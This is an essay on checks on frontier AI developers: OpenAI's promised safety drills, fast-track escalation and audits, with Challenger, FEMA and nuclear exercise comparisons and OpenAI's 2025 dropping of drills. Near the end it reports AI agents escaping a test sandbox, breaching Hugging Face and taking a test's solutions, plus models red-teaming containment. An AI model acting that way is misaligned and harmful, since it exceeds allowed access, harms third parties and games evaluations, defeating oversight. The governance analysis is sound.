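# Safety drills, fast-track processes and independent audits as checks on frontier AI developers

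## What OpenAI promised in 2023 and what accountability requires

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies' models could help an attacker break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and the company's own staff are usually the first to look for such dangers.

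In December 2023, OpenAI promised safety drills, a fast-track process and independent audits, which are all checks on how a developer handles what its staff find. A safety drill rehearses an emergency to test how people and decision procedures cope. A fast track takes an urgent safety issue to decision-makers ahead of the normal review cycle. In an independent audit, an outside body checks the company's claims and practices against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see.

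It did so in a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, the developer sets capability thresholds in advance and must strengthen protections if a model reaches one. By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as voluntary and notes that most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously.

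*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The grades measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But the wording affects how much the policies bind companies, because they attached phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" to large decisions such as pausing development, and an outsider can hardly show that a company broke a promise to consider something.

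### Why outsiders cannot simply check

Suppose a developer announces that it tested a new model for help with biological weapons and found nothing alarming. To check this, an outsider would need the model (including a version without its protections), the test questions, the exact test conditions, enough computing power to rerun the test, and someone who can interpret the result. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with litigation, lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI developers and the people who request evidence from them, including model access, data, expertise, computing power and software tools. A party that obtains the model may still lack the others.

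Trying out the public product does not solve the problem, because developers keep many versions of a model, some of which only their own employees use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of these internal models. A customer could learn very little of that by using the public product. Brundage and colleagues point out that published test results rarely give the precise conditions of a test or let readers see whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

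Some of the secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model might assist a bioweapons project would help people trying to build such weapons. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and conclude that more openness is not enough on its own and that someone independent has to see the confidential material. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their argument about incentives is still hard to dismiss. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also earns the money from the release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early.

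### The framework of 18 December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) appeared soon after the chief executive, Sam Altman, lost his job in November and regained it days later with a new board of directors, as TechFinitive's *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* noted.

The framework dealt with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. It covered four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, replicate or do AI research without human direction. In each category, the company would grade a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them, and enter both grades on a "Scorecard". Safeguards are measures that lower a model's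 risk, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. OpenAI would release only models graded medium or below with safeguards, and would continue developing only those graded high or below.

The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), "OpenAI Leadership" and the board of directors. The SAG, an internal committee with members from across the company, weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose, made the decision. The board could reverse that decision or order a different course.

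The SAG had a weaker position than its place in this chain suggests. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair after consulting the board, and the chair took any final decision on the group's behalf. OpenAI added in a parenthesis that leadership could decide without the SAG's participation, so the group had no power to "filibuster". The headline of SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) credits the safety team with a power that, according to the article's own first sentence, belonged to the board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 kept the parenthesis and describes the SAG as a group of "OpenAI leaders". When Stelling and colleagues graded that version, they gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 50% for the committee's ability to challenge management.

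### What the three provisions said

The clause on **safety drills** begins with the need to be ready for "fast-moving emergency scenarios". Staff would build "muscle memory" by practising default responses to situations the company could foresee. OpenAI also wanted to rehearse how to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". Unusually, the company was naming its own commercial interests and habits as things that might impair its response to an emergency.

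OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework states that "the SAG will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis". This is weaker than a promise of one drill a year, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had to call for drills but the yearly minimum was only a recommendation. OpenAI did not specify who would take part, what would count as a failure, or whether anyone outside the company would learn the results. It dropped the drills when it revised the framework in 2025.

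The **fast track** appeared in a different part of the document, among the ordinary procedures. The Preparedness team could ask the SAG to process its report urgently in "the rare case that a severe risk rapidly develops", and the SAG chair was to coordinate with leadership on any immediate reaction. OpenAI set no deadline in hours or days. It did not give other teams the right to request urgent processing, although any team could argue for changes to the framework itself.

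In one of the two worked examples in OpenAI's framework, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. It now expects the cybersecurity risk to reach critical within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for the fast track. The SAG and the chief executive agree with the evidence. OpenAI stops training the new model until safeguards can bring the risk down to high, and tightens security against theft. The board lets the decision stand, and an outside audit later confirms that the safeguards work. In both examples, each party agrees with the one before, so neither covers the case that surely matters, in which the chief executive thinks the Preparedness team is wrong.

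In the clause on **audits**, OpenAI promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would check the Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards to make sure that it reported its results accurately, "either by reproducing findings or by reviewing methodology to ensure soundness". Auditors who run the tests again can discover a misreported number, but they will repeat any flaw in the tests' design. Reviewing the methodology can reveal such a flaw, but it leaves the reported numbers unchecked. The clause required only one of these methods, so OpenAI could choose whichever cost less.

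The SAG would decide how often audits happened, and leadership or the board could also ask for one. OpenAI set no minimum or recommended frequency. In both worked examples, it qualified the audit with the wording "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". That proviso was probably realistic. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still judged that frontier AI auditing did not exist in the form they had in mind, though their standard is much more demanding than the 2023 clause. OpenAI has since reworded the clause.

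Decisions about both the drills and the audits would follow the standard process, in which the SAG chair makes a recommendation, leadership makes the final decision and the board may overrule it. A drill meant to show whether the chief executive holds up under commercial pressure would therefore depend on the chief executive's approval, unless the board stepped in. SD Times reported that the Preparedness team would regularly conduct drills and that the company would have outside audits done, but did not mention who would decide.

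### Testing a model, a safeguard or an organisation

People use "safety testing" for three activities that yield quite different knowledge.

A test of a model measures what the model can do. Testers remove the protections, often train the model further for the misuse they have in mind, and see how far it gets with, say, an attack on a well-defended computer system. In a test of a safeguard, the protections stay on and testers try to get past them. Both can involve red-teaming, which means looking for weaknesses by deliberately trying to make a model or safeguard fail.

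A test of an organisation examines how its people act. For example, a researcher might see an alarming result on a Friday evening, with a launch due on Monday. The test should show whether the warning reaches somebody who can stop the launch, and whether that person stops it. Testing the model cannot show this, because the model may behave exactly as the testers predicted while the company does nothing about the report.

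Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean judging a whole company by one part of it. In one of their examples, a developer protects its public service well but leaves the stored model poorly guarded. A thief who copies the model can run it without the safeguards that testers found solid. The error can also go the other way, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

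In the 2023 framework, the grade without safeguards came from testing the model, and the grade with safeguards reflected how well the protections worked. The audit clause covered both grades and the safeguards, but not how the company made its decisions. OpenAI would learn whether the fast-track procedure worked only by using or rehearsing it. Of the three provisions, only the drills tested the organisation.

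### Who could hold OpenAI to account

OpenAI listed the audits and drills under the heading "Accountability", a word that often means little more than good behaviour. Mark Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives it a narrower meaning that can be checked. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

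Several details of this account bear on OpenAI's promises:

- Publishing information is not enough, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it.
- Consequences have to be possible, though nobody needs to impose them in a given case. They may be informal, such as bad publicity, or take the form of a veto.
- The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman can expose bad management and leave it to parliament to act.
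- An actor may take on the obligation of its own accord, and Bovens gives voluntary audits as an example. So the fact that no law compelled OpenAI does not count against its promises.
- Accountability looks back at conduct. Steering a decision before anyone takes it is a form of control, which is a wider idea.

Bovens was thinking of public bodies, and a private company doesn't owe the public an account merely because it is powerful. But his questions about who the forum is and what it can do apply reasonably well to companies too.

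In the drills, the actor being held to account is the company, including its chief executive. The SAG could call for a drill, but the leadership appointed its members and it could only make recommendations. The board could question the company and overrule it, so only the board was a forum in Bovens's full sense. A drill may still be worth holding without a forum, because people can learn from a bad performance even if nobody punishes it. Bovens treats learning as one of the purposes of accountability, and it is the one drills serve best.

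The fast track is mostly a form of control, because it informs the people in charge before they decide. The record it leaves could also support accountability later. OpenAI promised to document reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and, with redactions, to its own staff. If leadership did not act on an urgent warning, the directors could at least find the warning and ask why.

Audits come closest to the definition, because the auditor is an outsider whose job is to question and judge. But the 2023 text gave auditors no power to delay a release and no right to publish their findings. Bovens calls accountability to this kind of forum "diagonal". An audit office has few powers of its own and gets its influence by reporting to a minister or parliament that does have power. At OpenAI, the body with that power was again the board.

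So all three provisions depended on the directors, who had strong formal powers, but it was unclear how freely they would use them. A month earlier, the board had used its strongest sanction by firing the chief executive, and within days he was back and the board had changed. Regulators, customers and the public had no role in the framework. They could criticise OpenAI if they learned that it had skipped a drill or an audit, but the framework did not require the company to tell them.

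## How a safety drill tests a company under pressure

OpenAI's 2023 clause on drills refers to "the pressures of our business or our culture". The business pressures include launch dates, rivals and revenue. Once a company has announced a date and promised the model to customers, postponing the launch costs money and embarrasses the people who made the promises. If a rival releases its own model the same week, each day of delay looks even more expensive.

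The cultural pressures come from colleagues and bosses. Staff may defer to a chief executive who plainly wants to launch, or worry about being the person who delays everyone. Testers also have a reason to keep quiet about doubtful results, since a false alarm visibly wastes other people's time and an unreported result may never come up again.

Drill organisers test how a company handles these pressures by applying them on purpose while staff respond to a made-up emergency. Fire drills leave this out because nobody gains anything by staying in a burning building, whereas people who stop a product launch may well lose a customer or their boss's goodwill.

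OpenAI has since changed its rules to allow for pressure from rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a revision with "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. According to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the revision also lets the company adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. There is a case for this, because one company's restraint protects people less when another company's model poses the same danger. But it also gives a manager who wants to launch a model a respectable argument for doing so, just when a rival has made everyone nervous. The same revision dropped the safety drills, which could have shown how OpenAI's staff would handle that argument.

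### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned managers and engineers involved in the launch decision. Their testimony gives an almost hour-by-hour account of how a correct warning failed to stop the launch.

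Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets for NASA and sealed their joints with rubber O-rings. Cold makes the rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared the effect to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, but the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C).

On a conference call that began at about 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled". Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then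 told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 pm Thiokol recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

NASA had already called off a launch that day because of high winds, and Mulloy testified that he thought a 53°F rule might have prevented any launch until April. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice "in order to accommodate a major customer". Deference to managers also mattered. Boisjoly testified that he would never deny them the right to decide for themselves after hearing an engineer, and he saw no point in doing more once they had decided.

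The burden of proof was also reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that his team tried that night to prove the motor would fail, and could not. Probably nobody could have, since earlier boosters had survived with damaged O-rings. The evidence justified only serious doubt, but that would have been enough to stop the launch under the usual rule.

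The participants disagreed afterwards about how much pressure there had been. Boisjoly felt it strongly, but Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking, and Hardy believed everyone had been free to speak. This is a reason to have observers at a drill, because managers may not notice the pressure they exert or give in to.

The warning went no further up. At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the issue belonged at his own level and his team had resolved it. Four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known. Yet NASA had held all the formal reviews in the prescribed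 order, so an auditor who checked only that the meetings took place would have found nothing missing.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 document, proposes a veto for each of the four groups in OpenAI's decision chain. It argues that such an arrangement would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could only advise. This is only partly convincing. Hardy had said on the call that he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so the contractor effectively had a veto, and its managers gave it up within half an hour. A veto might have worked if Boisjoly had held it, but perhaps not if it had belonged to Lund, the head of engineering. A company can use a drill to try to find out whether people will use their powers while an important customer is complaining.

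### Testing GPT-4o in one week

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, five months after it published the framework. The model was the company's first big chance to apply the new rules, according to the Sun Journal, but testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises reporting by the Washington Post, adds that members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

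A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team agreed that the company had compressed the timetable and said that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, Windows Central reported. OpenAI's own account of the model's testing describes work by more than 100 outside red-teamers between early March and late June. The two accounts can both be true, because the single week was for the new tests of catastrophic risk, while the red-teaming was a separate exercise that continued after the release.

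The case against OpenAI rests largely on anonymous sources, and employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode is not evidence that the model was dangerous. It does suggest that OpenAI limited the testing time to meet a launch date, when it should have waited for the results before setting one. It doesn't show what the company's leaders would have done if an alarming result had arrived on the sixth day, with the party already planned. A drill can test this, because its organisers can supply such a result.

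### Tabletop, functional, full-scale and unannounced exercises

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out the US government's standard method for rehearsing emergencies in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020). FEMA wrote it for the public bodies and other organisations that respond to disasters, but most of it applies just as well to a company.

In a **tabletop exercise**, people meet to discuss how they would respond to a scenario. A facilitator presents the problems, and FEMA wants participants to know they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". These exercises are cheap and good for finding gaps in a plan. Executives at an AI company might discover in an afternoon that nobody knows who can postpone a launch when the chief executive is travelling. But a tabletop exercise is a poor test of behaviour under pressure, because participants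 can say they would stop the launch without facing the consequences of stopping it.

In a **functional exercise**, people do their actual jobs in real time, although the organisers usually simulate any movement of staff and equipment. New events keep arriving, typically at management level, and evaluators compare what people do with what the plans require. This type of exercise most closely matches what OpenAI promised. Staff would actually send messages, call meetings and write recommendations about an invented test result.

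In a **full-scale exercise**, a company actually moves people and resources, often alongside other organisations. A developer could withdraw a model from its servers, switch customers to an older version and alert a government contact. That would test whether the technical steps work, but it could disrupt the service.

FEMA uses the word "drill" more narrowly than OpenAI did. In HSEEP, FEMA's exercise program, a drill checks a single operation or function against an established standard. It might test whether the engineer on duty can shut down access to a model within fifteen minutes. FEMA adds that clearly defined procedures must exist before the drill. OpenAI's fast track had no deadline, so an observer could have timed the response but would have had no standard to judge it by.

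An **unannounced exercise** is one that participants do not expect. It is not one of HSEEP's seven exercise types, which differ in what people do. In principle, organisers can make any exercise in which people act a surprise. Surprise is the best way to learn whether anyone answers an urgent message on a Saturday night. But somebody may mistake the invented emergency for a real one and tell a customer or a journalist, so at least a few people outside the exercise need to know about it.

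FEMA recommends a series of exercises of increasing complexity. An AI developer could sensibly start with a tabletop exercise to fix flaws in the plan, then hold a functional exercise to see whether people follow it.

### How to build a drill

Planning a drill begins with an objective that participants can fail to meet, such as "A tester's warning reaches the board within 24 hours, unaltered, during a launch week." An observer can check the time and compare the warning the tester sent with the one the board received. An objective like "Improve our safety culture" is too vague to test.

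HSEEP needs some adaptation here. FEMA calls the early and frequent involvement of senior leaders the key to a successful exercise programme, which is sensible when the leaders want to know how well their emergency crews perform. But a drill about commercial pressure also tests the leaders. A chief executive who helps to write the scenario knows what is coming and can steer it away from awkward questions. It would be better for the directors to approve the objective and for someone outside the launch team to write the scenario, so that the executives know only that a drill will happen sometime during the year.

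The scenario should contain a technical problem and a reason to ignore it. The technical result should be ambiguous, since almost anyone would stop a launch if the evidence were overwhelming. Challenger's managers had inconclusive data, which made it easier to talk themselves into launching.

Organisers then prepare timed pieces of new information, called "injects". Under HSEEP, they keep a master list of when each event happens, who delivers it, who receives it and what the recipient should do. They also hold some messages in reserve in case the players get stuck. Some injects come from people playing outsiders. A handbook from CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, calls these people simulators and gives media reporters and next of kin as examples. In an AI company's drill, they could play an impatient customer or an investor.

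**Observers** watch the drill without helping. In CISA's scheme, each evaluator covers one area of the exercise and records performance against targets and critical tasks that the planners set beforehand. At an AI developer, one observer might follow the warning as it passes between staff while another sits with the executives. Observers should not report to anyone whose conduct they assess.

What they **measure** depends on the objective, but four things seem worth recording in any drill of this kind:

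- how long the warning took to reach each person who needed it
- what the warning lost on the way, for instance when "we recommend against launching" became "some people had a concern"
- whether anyone relaxed a threshold or demanded proof of danger after the commercial pressure began
- how many people had doubts that they did not voice, which observers can learn from confidential interviews straight afterwards

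A company could go further by giving the same technical result to two comparable teams and telling only one of them about the rival and the customers. If only that team decides to launch, the pressure may have made the difference, but two teams are too few to be sure.

After the exercise, the organisers write an **after-action report** on strengths and weaknesses, together with a plan for improvement. FEMA's *HSEEP Information Sheet* (2020) lists root cause analysis among the methods for this stage and says that corrective actions should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. For example, "By 1 March, the head of security gives two deputies the authority to suspend a launch" meets that standard, but "Remind staff to escalate concerns" does not.

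The last step is a re-test. FEMA expects organisations to track corrective actions to completion, but a completed action may not have solved the problem. The two deputies may have their new authority on paper but be too nervous to use it. To find out, the company has to put them under pressure again with a different scenario.

### A worked example: five days before a launch

In this invented scenario, a developer plans to release a model on Tuesday at 10:00. The developer's published safety framework forbids release if the model can break into well-defended computer networks, unless tested safeguards prevent this. The exercise runs in real time from Thursday morning to Saturday noon.

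| Time | What the players learn | What the observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00 | With a new way of prompting, the model broke into a well-defended test network in one of ten attempts. A month ago it never succeeded. | When the tester reports this, and to whom |
| Thursday 11:30 | A senior engineer suspects a scoring error. A rerun will take until Friday evening. | Whether the report goes up now or waits for the rerun |
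| Thursday 14:00 | A rival releases its model. Someone playing a large customer threatens to switch if the launch slips. | Whether the customer comes up in the safety discussion, and who raises it |
| Thursday 17:00 | Someone playing a product manager asks the tester to prove that the model is dangerous. | Whether anyone answers that the launch team has to show that it is safe enough |
| Friday 09:00 | The chair of the safety committee is on a long flight. | How long it takes a deputy to step in |
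| Friday 20:00 | The rerun finds no scoring error. The model succeeds in two of ten attempts. | Whether the summary for the chief executive contains both results and the remaining doubts |
| Saturday 09:00 | The launch team proposes to release on time with extra monitoring that nobody has tested. | Who decides, on what evidence, and what the directors have seen |

The organisers have to write down what counts as a pass before Thursday, or they will be tempted to call whatever happens a success. In this example, the company passes if it meets all of these conditions:

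- The warning reaches the safety committee's chair or deputy by 14:00 on Thursday, and the chief executive and the board by 10:00 on Friday.
- The tester's own words and any disagreement travel with it.
- Someone with the authority to do so suspends the launch until there is a decision, without first asking for proof of danger.
- By noon on Saturday, the chief executive has recorded a decision, with reasons, that complies with the company's published framework.

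The company could pass without cancelling the launch, either by postponing it or by releasing a version without the dangerous ability. Releasing on Tuesday with untested monitoring would fail the drill because the framework forbids it, even if everyone had communicated promptly and politely. A drill that scored only the speed of communication would not detect this failure.

In some years, the rerun should reveal a scoring error, so that launching on time is the right decision. If every drill ends with a stopped launch, staff will learn that the organisers want them to stop, and the company will learn little about their judgement. A false alarm also lets the company practise treating the tester well afterwards, which probably encourages future warnings more than any instruction to speak up.

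### What nuclear security exercises show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used mock attacks for many years to test the guards at nuclear power plants. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 describes the method. Each plant has a "force-on-force" inspection every three years. Inspectors first study the site, talk to staff and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant. They then design attacks aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from members of the US Special Operations Command.

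In the second phase, mock attackers try to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic equipment simulates weapons and explosives. One group of the plant's guards takes part in the exercise while another continues to protect the site.

In 2025, the NRC carried out 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. "Marginal" means that the attackers "destroyed" part of a set of vital equipment, but the guards stopped them from destroying all of it. Between 2018 and 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

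A success rate of 91% in 2025 could mean that the guards are good, that the attacks are too easy, or that plants prepare especially well when they know an inspection is due, and the results alone don't show which. The failures are easier to interpret. Two sites did not carry out their protective strategy effectively even though their guards had every reason to do their best, and the NRC requires protective measures where necessary while a plant corrects a significant weakness. An AI developer should likewise learn more from a failed drill than from a passed one.

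The NRC may also rate an exercise "indeterminate" if guards defeat the attackers by using methods that contradict their training or that nobody anticipated in the site's plan. The equivalent in an AI company would be a drill in which the tester bypasses the official channel and calls a director she happens to know. The warning would arrive, but the company still wouldn't know whether its procedure works.

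Two features of the programme do not carry over so easily. Guards have no commercial motive to let the attackers win, so we can learn little from these exercises about how people choose between safety and revenue. The exercises are also run by a regulator, the NRC, whereas OpenAI was to run its own drills. US law requires the NRC to report the results to Congress every year, with the sensitive details in a separate, non-public document.

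The nuclear programme is moving towards more self-testing. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC plans to watch a single exercise run by the plant operator instead of running its own. Operators may know their weak points better than visiting inspectors, but they will have more influence over how hard the test is. The NRC rated all eight ineffective exercises as findings of very low security significance, so even under its own inspections a failure has had fairly mild consequences.

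### Would people behave the same way in a real emergency?

Staff know when they are in a drill, which is a good reason to distrust a pass. People tend to follow the rules when they know they are being watched, and an executive who would push for a launch in real life may act responsibly for the two days of a drill. This matters less for failures, because people who cannot handle a warning on their best behaviour are unlikely to do better on an ordinary day. A drill can also expose problems that depend very little on what staff believe, such as a missing telephone number or a deputy who lacks the authority to stop a launch.

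Some surprise helps. The organisers can send the first alarming result without notice, record what happens in the next few hours, and then tell staff that it is an exercise. Keeping up the pretence for days would be reckless, because staff might delay a real release or alert the authorities, and they would have reason to doubt the next genuine alarm.

A related objection is that organisers can rehearse only what they can imagine. OpenAI's clause referred to "foreseeable scenarios", and the worst emergencies may not be foreseeable. Even a foreseeable scenario can surprise the players if the organisers keep it from them. ShakeOut, which promotes earthquake drills, provides a template handbook for people who run and evaluate exercises, and says players should not receive it. More importantly, the organisational problem recurs even when the technical one is new. Someone has to notice a danger,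 tell a person with authority and be believed. Those steps failed before the Challenger launch. A company can practise them with an invented cyber result even if its next real emergency involves biology. Staff can still become skilled at the drills themselves, so a company should occasionally have someone new write the scenario.

The objection that no drill imposes the real losses of delay is harder to answer. The company loses no customers when colleagues play them, and a chief executive can postpone an imaginary launch while the real one stays on schedule. With the board's agreement, the company could give the drill some real consequences by holding back a minor release for a day or two, so that people have to explain an actual delay. The harm to a large developer would be modest, and still far less than that of losing weeks to a rival with a flagship model.

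The directors can also compare drills with real launches by checking when the company set the launch date, how much time the testers asked for and how much they got. If executives suspend every imaginary launch but cut real tests to a week, as OpenAI's staff described in 2024, the directors should give more weight to the real launches. Drills can reveal confusion, missing authority and bad habits, and give people practice in overcoming them. They reveal much less about how much money a company would give up for safety, because in a drill it gives up almost none.

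## Whether red-teaming a model can replace drilling the company

OpenAI dropped its safety drills on 15 April 2025, when it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In the tenth of twelve entries in a change log at the back of the document, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of "a more durable approach", by which it meant continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. The rest of the framework contains no drills, so "deprioritize" understated the change. In its announcement that day, OpenAI called the changes "targeted improvements" and did not mention drills.

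Neither document reports that OpenAI ever held a safety drill. Under the yearly minimum recommended in 2023, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) should have called for at least one by then. The change log's wording is consistent with OpenAI having held a drill and learned little from it, or never having held one. Since OpenAI had not promised to publish the results, its silence is weak evidence either way.

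About three weeks before the change, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had given up his post as head of the Preparedness team, and his predecessor had lost the job the previous July, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put all safety governance under the SAG and spread the preparedness work across several teams. The turnover and reorganization may have left no one clearly responsible for the drills, but they don't explain the decision, since Candela had helped to prepare the new framework.

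### The case for dropping drills

OpenAI gave only half a sentence of reasoning. A fuller version of the argument might run like this:

1. When a dangerous model causes harm, it does so because a safeguard failed.
2. Models and safeguards change all the time, so people who test them continuously will find failures that a yearly exercise would miss.
3. A company that already tests its safeguards continuously therefore gains little from a yearly drill.

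There are good reasons to think red-teaming a model could replace drilling the company. Red-teamers find specific faults, engineers fix them, and the red-teamers can attack again to see whether the fixes hold. OpenAI says its work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, led to practical security improvements. That work included joint red-teaming of the safeguards against biological misuse. A drill would have found none of the faults that the red-teamers found, because its organisers invent the technical problem.

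If a company could do only one of the two, it should probably choose red-teaming, because any malicious user can exploit a hole in a safeguard, while a bad decision procedure causes harm only when the company has a warning to respond to. But drills and red-teaming mostly take up different people's time, so a company with OpenAI's resources can do both.

### Is it always a safeguard that fails?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* explains that the agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test. They used an unknown flaw in OpenAI's own software to reach the internet, then accessed the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database. The incident supports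 the argument for red-teaming, because red-teamers might have found the flaw, while executives in a drill almost certainly would not have.

Even here, people had decided where to put the safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. That may have been a reasonable choice at the time, but it was a decision about how much risk to leave unmonitored, and red-teaming the model cannot show how managers make such decisions.

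In other cases, no safeguard failed. In 2024, OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a week to meet a launch date. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had identified the danger, much as red-teamers would, but their managers overruled them.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a much broader charge in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These allegations don't establish what OpenAI's culture is like, but they concern exactly what the company had once planned to test with its drills. A record of past drills would have been useful evidence for one side or the other.

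### After the red-teamer succeeds

Suppose a red-teamer gets past the protections on a model that OpenAI plans to release next week. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence" that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it will check the information and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for either step. The SAG can ask for more tests or recommend stronger protections, but it will "strive" to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI's leadership then decides whether to launch and may accept any remaining risk.

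At each of these steps, somebody can decide, perhaps rightly, that the flaw is too small to justify a delay. The red-teamer's report is the same whatever they decide, so the company can collect hundreds of such reports without learning what its managers do under pressure.

A defender of OpenAI's approach could fairly reply that every serious finding tests the managers more realistically than a drill, because the stakes are real. But the cases that matter most are rare. A company may go years without a serious but ambiguous finding that arrives days before a big launch, just as a rival releases its own model. Drill organisers can stage that combination whenever they like.

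OpenAI's idea of testing safeguards also leaves some room for people. In an appendix to the 2025 framework, it lists ways to measure whether a safeguard works, and several of them depend on staff:

- how quickly human monitoring teams detect misuse and act on it
- how long the company takes to close a newly discovered way around a model's refusals
- whether people with the relevant expertise understand a monitor's warning and act on it before significant harm occurs

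A company that ran all these tests would, in effect, be drilling part of its workforce. However, OpenAI describes the list as illustrative and warns readers not to treat it as a checklist of what the company will do. The tests also cover only the people who handle alerts and repairs, not the executives who decide on a launch.

### Does testing more often help?

OpenAI had a sound reason to want tests it could repeat quickly. It said in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often, and a test result from January may be of little use in judging a model released in June. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that the new framework appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, the company's chief of preparedness, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

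By late 2026, the red-teaming had become more or less continuous. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company tests the sealed-off systems in which it trains its models. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be kept apart from. No human team could keep this up day and night, and human attackers may miss routes that a very capable model would find.

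Continuous testing is better than yearly testing for finding holes in a safeguard, but even continuous testing does not show how managers behave.

A year is also a sensible interval for testing people, who change more slowly than software. Under the 2025 framework, SAG members serve for one year, though leadership can reappoint them, and the chair is expected to rotate. A new chair might never have handled an urgent warning. An annual drill would let every member practise at least once per term.

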